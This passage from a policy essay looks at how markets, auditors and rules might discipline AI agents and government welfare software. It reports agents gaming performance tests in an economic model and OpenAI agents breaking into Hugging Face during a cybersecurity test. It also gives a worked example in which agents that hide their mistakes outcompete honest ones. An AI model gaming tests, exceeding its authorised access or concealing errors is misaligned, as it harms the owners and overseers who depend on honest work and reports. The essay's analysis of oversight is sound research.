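Markets might also restrain AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, by making misbehaviour costly. Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, examines this in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. In his model, each firm gives an agent an amount A of computing capacity. The agent diverts part of it, b, to something the owner doesn't want, such as gaming a performance test, and uses the rest for useful work. It chooses b to maximise

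m × profit(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

Here m is the share of profit the firm expects to keep after allowing for possible disasters, and ψ is the weight the agent puts on its test score. The constant b₀ controls how quickly the benefit of further diversion shrinks.

Falling wages discourage the agents from diverting capacity. If agents everywhere divert more, employees have less useful AI work to build on, so firms want fewer employees and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. Because the agents care partly about profit, this gives them more reason to do that work.

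A shared risk weakens this restraint. Diverted capacity can harm other firms, as in Pinter's example from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In his model, more total diversion raises the chance of a disaster that hits every firm. A disaster would wipe out profits but not the agents' test scores, so as the risk rises, m falls, useful work matters less to the agents, and they divert even more.

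The same economy can therefore end up in very different states. In one of Pinter's examples, agents may divert about 3% of capacity, and firms then expect to keep about 86% of their income. But agents may also divert about 87%, and firms then expect to keep only about 2%. The firms and agents are the same in both cases except for what they expect everyone else to do.

Pinter asked AI models from four families, including Claude and GPT, to suggest realistic values. Their central estimates implied that agents would divert 1–7% of capacity and that the chance of a shared disaster was 0.1–1.3%. In two of the 36 scenarios they supplied, the chance of disaster was far higher, at about 68% and 83%. These figures are the AI models' guesses, and Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory, so his argument about how prices work is more useful than the numbers.

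Pinter also finds that firms may invest too much in AI because each ignores the risk it adds for the others. But in an example with two industries, one invests too little, so we can't assume that less AI would always be better.

Wages would restrain an agent in a benefits office much less, because the office doesn't earn a profit and spends less when the agent wrongly refuses a claim. Even in a private firm, the restraint protects what the owner wants, which Korinek and Balwit would call direct alignment. Pinter leaves to future research a market where firms switch between competing AI providers, so his model doesn't test whether Collina and colleagues are right about vendors.

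### Selection among the agents themselves

Pinter keeps the agents' goals fixed, but he mentions two papers in which selection can change them. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes treat AI as software that spreads copies of itself. In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), Sylvain Chassang asks whether agents aligned with human welfare can survive among other agents they have to deal with. In both settings, Price's equation implies that agents that serve people well will become more common only if doing so helps them spread.

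Suppose half of all agents report their own mistakes and half don't. Reporting takes time, so firms get slightly less work from the agents that report, and in each round they make 2% more copies of the agents that don't. After 100 rounds, the agents that don't report their mistakes make up 88% of the total, even though no developer intended to build dishonest agents and no customer asked for them. The honest agents would spread instead if customers could see the mistakes and preferred agents that reported them.

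## What rules would make competition reward benefit to citizens?

Accuracy can help software win business only if someone counts its mistakes and shows the results to buyers and voters. Governments could require this. They could also make it cheaper to leave a vendor, set minimum standards that apply everywhere, and give people stronger rights to challenge decisions. These rules correct different faults in the competition, and several work badly on their own.

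### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that are likely to cause serious pollution have had to submit yearly audits of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict in other respects. Auditors needed a certificate, which the regulator could withdraw for false reporting, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

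Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing all the required samples at a textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking them all.

The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories and changed four things:

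1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

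Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particulates in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% of factories exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut this to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding better auditors.

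The newly audited factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Limiting the influence of a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The evidence that audits became more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence that the air and water became cleaner.

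Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that rechecks alone would have been weak, since a factory that chooses its auditor will still look for a lenient one. Penalties probably mattered too. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten of these factories. Similarly, an honest audit of a welfare office may change little if nobody can make the office respond.

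### Rechecking benefit decisions

The equivalent for welfare benefits would be an independent office that draws a random sample of decisions every month, including refusals. Experienced caseworkers from another region would decide each claim again without seeing the software's answer, and a central fund would pay them. The office would publish the error rates by vendor and by place.

Comparing two vendors takes larger samples than checking one. The margin of error for the difference between their error rates is about

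1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. If one vendor's software wrongly refuses 6% of the people it refuses and another's 4%, samples of 400 each give a margin of three percentage points, which is too wide to tell them apart. Samples of 1,000 bring it down to 1.9 points, which is just enough. That would be a lot of work for one agency, but ten agencies with the same software would need to recheck only 100 refusals each. The GovAI Coalition, which Kuehnert and colleagues report has grown to more than 600 public bodies, could organise something like this. It would have to compare similar claims, or a vendor whose customers handle many complicated cases would look worse than it is.

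American food aid already works partly this way. States recheck a random sample of cases every month, including refusals, and federal reviewers check some of the states' work. The government publishes the results by state but not by software vendor, so voters can compare states, but buyers can't easily compare products.

Many agencies would rather not measure their AI's performance if the result might embarrass them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) proposes an incentive for them to do so. American courts would defer more readily to an agency that had audited its AI against set standards of accuracy, quality and fairness. The agency would also keep a file on each system's purpose, tests and versions, and an update that effectively changed a rule would need the same legal process as changing the rule openly. No court has adopted this proposal, and an agency that picked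 its own auditor could buy a lenient audit, as Gujarat's factories did. Assigning auditors at random would help here too.

### Paying for results

Measuring mistakes won't change what vendors build if they earn the same however many mistakes their systems make. An agency could therefore tie the fee to results, but it matters a great deal which result it chooses. Of the two fraud systems described earlier, System A catches 200 frauds and refuses 200 honest people, while System B catches 270 and refuses 1,230. Of the honest people each refuses, a tenth appeal and win.

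| What the contract pays | Vendor A earns | Vendor B earns |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 for each refusal that stands | $380,000 | $1,377,000 |
| $1,000 for each real fraud, minus $500 for each honest person refused | $100,000 | −$345,000 |

The first contract rewards the vendor for harming people who don't appeal. The second gives the vendor a good reason to avoid mistakes, but the agency can use this contract only if independent rechecks provide the figures.

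The Gujarat experiment provides some evidence that such payments work. The pollution levels that auditors reported at the experimental factories had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began. This suggests that auditors became more honest, but everyone in the new system started receiving the pay at once, so another change at the same time may have caused the jump.

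The American food programme shows what can go wrong. It used to pay bonuses to states with low error rates, and the states did the first round of checks. In 2017, Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about $7 million to settle federal allegations that they had biased those checks to make their error rates look better. Congress ended the bonuses in 2018. Under a 2025 law, states with high payment error rates are due to start paying part of the cost of food benefits in late 2027. But wrongly refusing a family doesn't count as a payment error, because the family receives no payment, so a state worried about the penalty may find it safer to refuse a doubtful claim.

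Paying vendors for results is most likely to help when someone with no stake in the results measures them, the vendor can influence them, and the payment formula counts mistakes in both directions. If any of these conditions is missing, a flat fee is probably safer.

### Making it possible to leave

Published error rates are of little use to an agency that can't afford to change vendors. Portability means being able to take records and working arrangements to another vendor. The government would own the claims data, the log of past decisions and the reasons staff gave for overruling the software. The contract would require the vendor to export all of this in a common format, and the agency would test the export every year to find problems before the contract ends.

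In the earlier example, a rival whose system was worth $500,000 more to the agency still lost, because switching cost $600,000. If portability cut that cost to $200,000, the agency would gain $300,000 by switching, even if the current vendor lowered its price as far as it could.

Telephone numbers are a useful precedent. Until 1993, American businesses that switched toll-free providers had to give up their numbers. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T lowered its prices once customers could keep their numbers. The European Union's Data Act applies the same idea to cloud computing. Since September 2025, it has required providers to help customers move, and it is due to ban switching charges in January 2027.

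Short contracts also make it easier to leave, but a vendor that may lose the work in a year has little reason to adapt its software to an agency's unusual rules. A longer contract that lets the agency leave if the error rate passes an agreed limit would avoid much of this problem. Agencies also need to measure errors when they make software easier to replace. If they can see only price and speed, easier switching will let them move more quickly to software that makes more hidden mistakes.

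### A minimum that no place may undercut

Minimum standards limit how far places can lower their protections to save money or attract business. A national law might require a person to review every refusal, or set a maximum rate of wrongful refusals. The standards have to be law because, as Prabhakar and colleagues point out, nobody faces a penalty for ignoring voluntary guidance, though it may be more detailed than a statute.

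The three systems from the first section had benefits to citizens of 9, 6 and 3, and in the bad case the worst grew fastest. Suppose a legal minimum bans the worst system and its customers divide equally between the other two. The average benefit rises from 6 to 7.5. But the system worth 6 still grows faster than the one worth 9, so after another round the average slips to 7.3, and it keeps falling towards 6. The minimum limits how far competition can lower the average, but for competition to raise it, buyers need a reason to prefer the better system.

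Vanberg and Kerber would object that a uniform rule stops governments from discovering something better. This is a serious objection to rules about design, since a law that required today's best method would block better ones developed later. The objection is weaker for limits on results, because an agency could meet a limit on wrongful refusals with any software, or with none. If its method worked especially well, other agencies could copy it. The law should also limit wrongful payments, or agencies could comply most easily by approving every claim.

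Governments could also allow exceptions for small, closely supervised trials, which regulators call sandboxes. Amsterdam's three-month pilot would have fitted well into one. But the American pollution studies suggest that governments under a common minimum standard may still compete by enforcing it less, so a government should not run the office that checks its own compliance.

### Rights for people who can't leave

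Even if the software works well on average, someone who loses a benefit needs a way to get it back. Four rights help: notice that software played a part in the decision, an explanation of the facts it relied on, an appeal, and review by a person who can change the result. These rights let people challenge a decision when they can't move to another state or choose another agency.

The law already gives people some ways to contest decisions about them. In 1970, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. This protects people better than a hearing months later, when they may already have lost their homes. European data protection law generally lets people contest important decisions made entirely by machines and ask for a human to intervene.

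But few people use such rights. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers compete to provide publicly funded health cover to older Americans, and they often decide before a treatment whether they will pay for it. The health research organisation KFF found that patients or their doctors appealed only about 12% of refusals in 2023. Insurers at least partly reversed about 82% of the refusals that were appealed. People with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the other refusals may not have been wrong as often. Still, because so few people appeal, an insurer can save a lot of money from refusals it would reverse on appeal.

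Appeals can't replace random rechecks, because rechecks also cover people who are too ill, busy or discouraged to complain. Free advice, a simple form and continued payments until the appeal is over would help more people appeal. The government may never recover the money it pays to people who lose, but an agency can estimate that cost from past appeals and compare it with the harm of leaving eligible people without an income.

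The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them. A tired official with 90 seconds per case will tend to agree with the computer. Agencies can improve these reviews by giving reviewers enough time and having them decide before they see the software's answer. Agencies can also include cases with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

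### What public registers leave out

People can recheck or challenge a system only if they know it exists. Public registers provide that information. Caputo reports that the US federal inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, of which agencies had classed 445 as "high-impact". Entries describe each system's purpose and whether it is in use yet. For high-impact systems, agencies also report on safeguards such as testing and appeals.

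The inventory leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the states, although the states run unemployment insurance and decide most claims for food aid. It also doesn't require agencies to publish error rates.

Britain's register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, includes more detail about each system, such as its supplier, its data, its known risks and how staff oversee it. But departments were slow to fill it in. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025, about a year after the government made the standard compulsory for central departments. The number has grown since. The standard allows exemptions, for example on security grounds, and a department can complete a record without publishing how often its system is wrong.

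In 2024, campaigners used a freedom of information request to obtain an internal test of software that looked for fraud in British benefit claims. The test showed that the software picked out people for investigation at different rates depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality.

Letting agencies classify their own systems creates another gap. California has required an inventory of state agencies' high-risk automated decision systems since 2024, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). When the state's technology department asked nearly 200 public bodies, none reported having a high-risk system, even though the prison service was using software to score people's risk of reoffending. New York City had a similar problem with a 2021 law that requires employers to get their AI hiring tools audited. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published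 audits from only 18. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites this law as one whose scope is too narrow to change what employers do.

Agencies sometimes argue that openness helps people cheat. This can be a good reason to keep a fraud model's exact rules secret, but not its error rate, which doesn't show anyone how to avoid detection.

### Regulators that compete for clients

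In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark propose that private regulators compete for clients, an idea they first set out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). A government would choose the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators to achieve it. Every company in the market would have to hire one, but could choose which and switch later. The regulators would set detailed requirements, monitor their clients and penalise violations. The government would test random samples of the results and could suspend or revoke a regulator's licence.

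Governments struggle to attract engineers and investors to regulation, and Hadfield and Clark hope that profits would draw them in. Clark has an interest in the outcome, since he co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that for-profit regulators would oversee. For welfare software, a legislature could set limits on wrongful refusals and wrongful payments. One regulator might then recheck claims by hand, while another might build software to search for suspicious patterns of refusals.

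In their model, private regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because all of them must meet the government's target to keep their licences. This depends on the government noticing when a regulator misses the target. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage investments chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and those agencies gave top ratings to many investments that later failed. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia on two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

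Hadfield and Clark reply that the rating agencies lacked supervision. The law shielded them from liability for mistaken ratings, and no government body formally oversaw them. They draw the same lesson from the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which followed years of underfunded oversight by the American aviation regulator. They add that supervising five or ten private regulators is easier than supervising 1,000 companies, and that competing regulators would have a reason to expose any that cheated.

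This is a reasonable answer, but under the old system Gujarat's auditors also needed certificates that they could lose, and they still filed false reports on a huge scale. The model would be safer if the government assigned regulators to companies and gave more work to the accurate ones. The regulators would then compete to satisfy the government instead of the companies they check.

How the government pays the regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models such a market mathematically, warns against paying them only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because companies may adjust to how hard the regulators are looking. It recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money if they miss something they should have found.

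The model is harder to apply to public-sector AI systems, because the government that sets the target may also benefit from missing it. A minister who wants a smaller welfare bill could set a very high limit on wrongful refusals. A legislature, court or higher level of government would have to set the target instead. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model can't create the political will to regulate.

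### Where the proposals stand

Several American states took up parts of this idea in 2026. California's governor signed two laws in September, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January, sets up what Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme, according to Fathom, a group that promotes the idea, and Virginia ordered a study.

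Illinois went further with a law that requires outside audits of AI developers. As of July 2026, no other state had such a law, according to DLA Piper (2026). Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the profession the law relies on doesn't exist yet. The law could create that profession by creating demand for it, as laws on company accounts did for accountants, but the first audits may be poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to design tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know.

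In June, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress published a draft bill under which a federal centre would license organisations to watch the most powerful models for catastrophic risks. These organisations would report serious problems to the US attorney general and to participating states, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

Payment for evaluations remains a weak point. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that OpenAI paid for the computing, worth about $400,000, that the independent evaluator METR used to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. But an evaluator that needs the developer's money to investigate may not always be able to do so.

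These measures mostly concern the companies that develop AI. None of them would require a welfare agency to recheck the claims it refuses.
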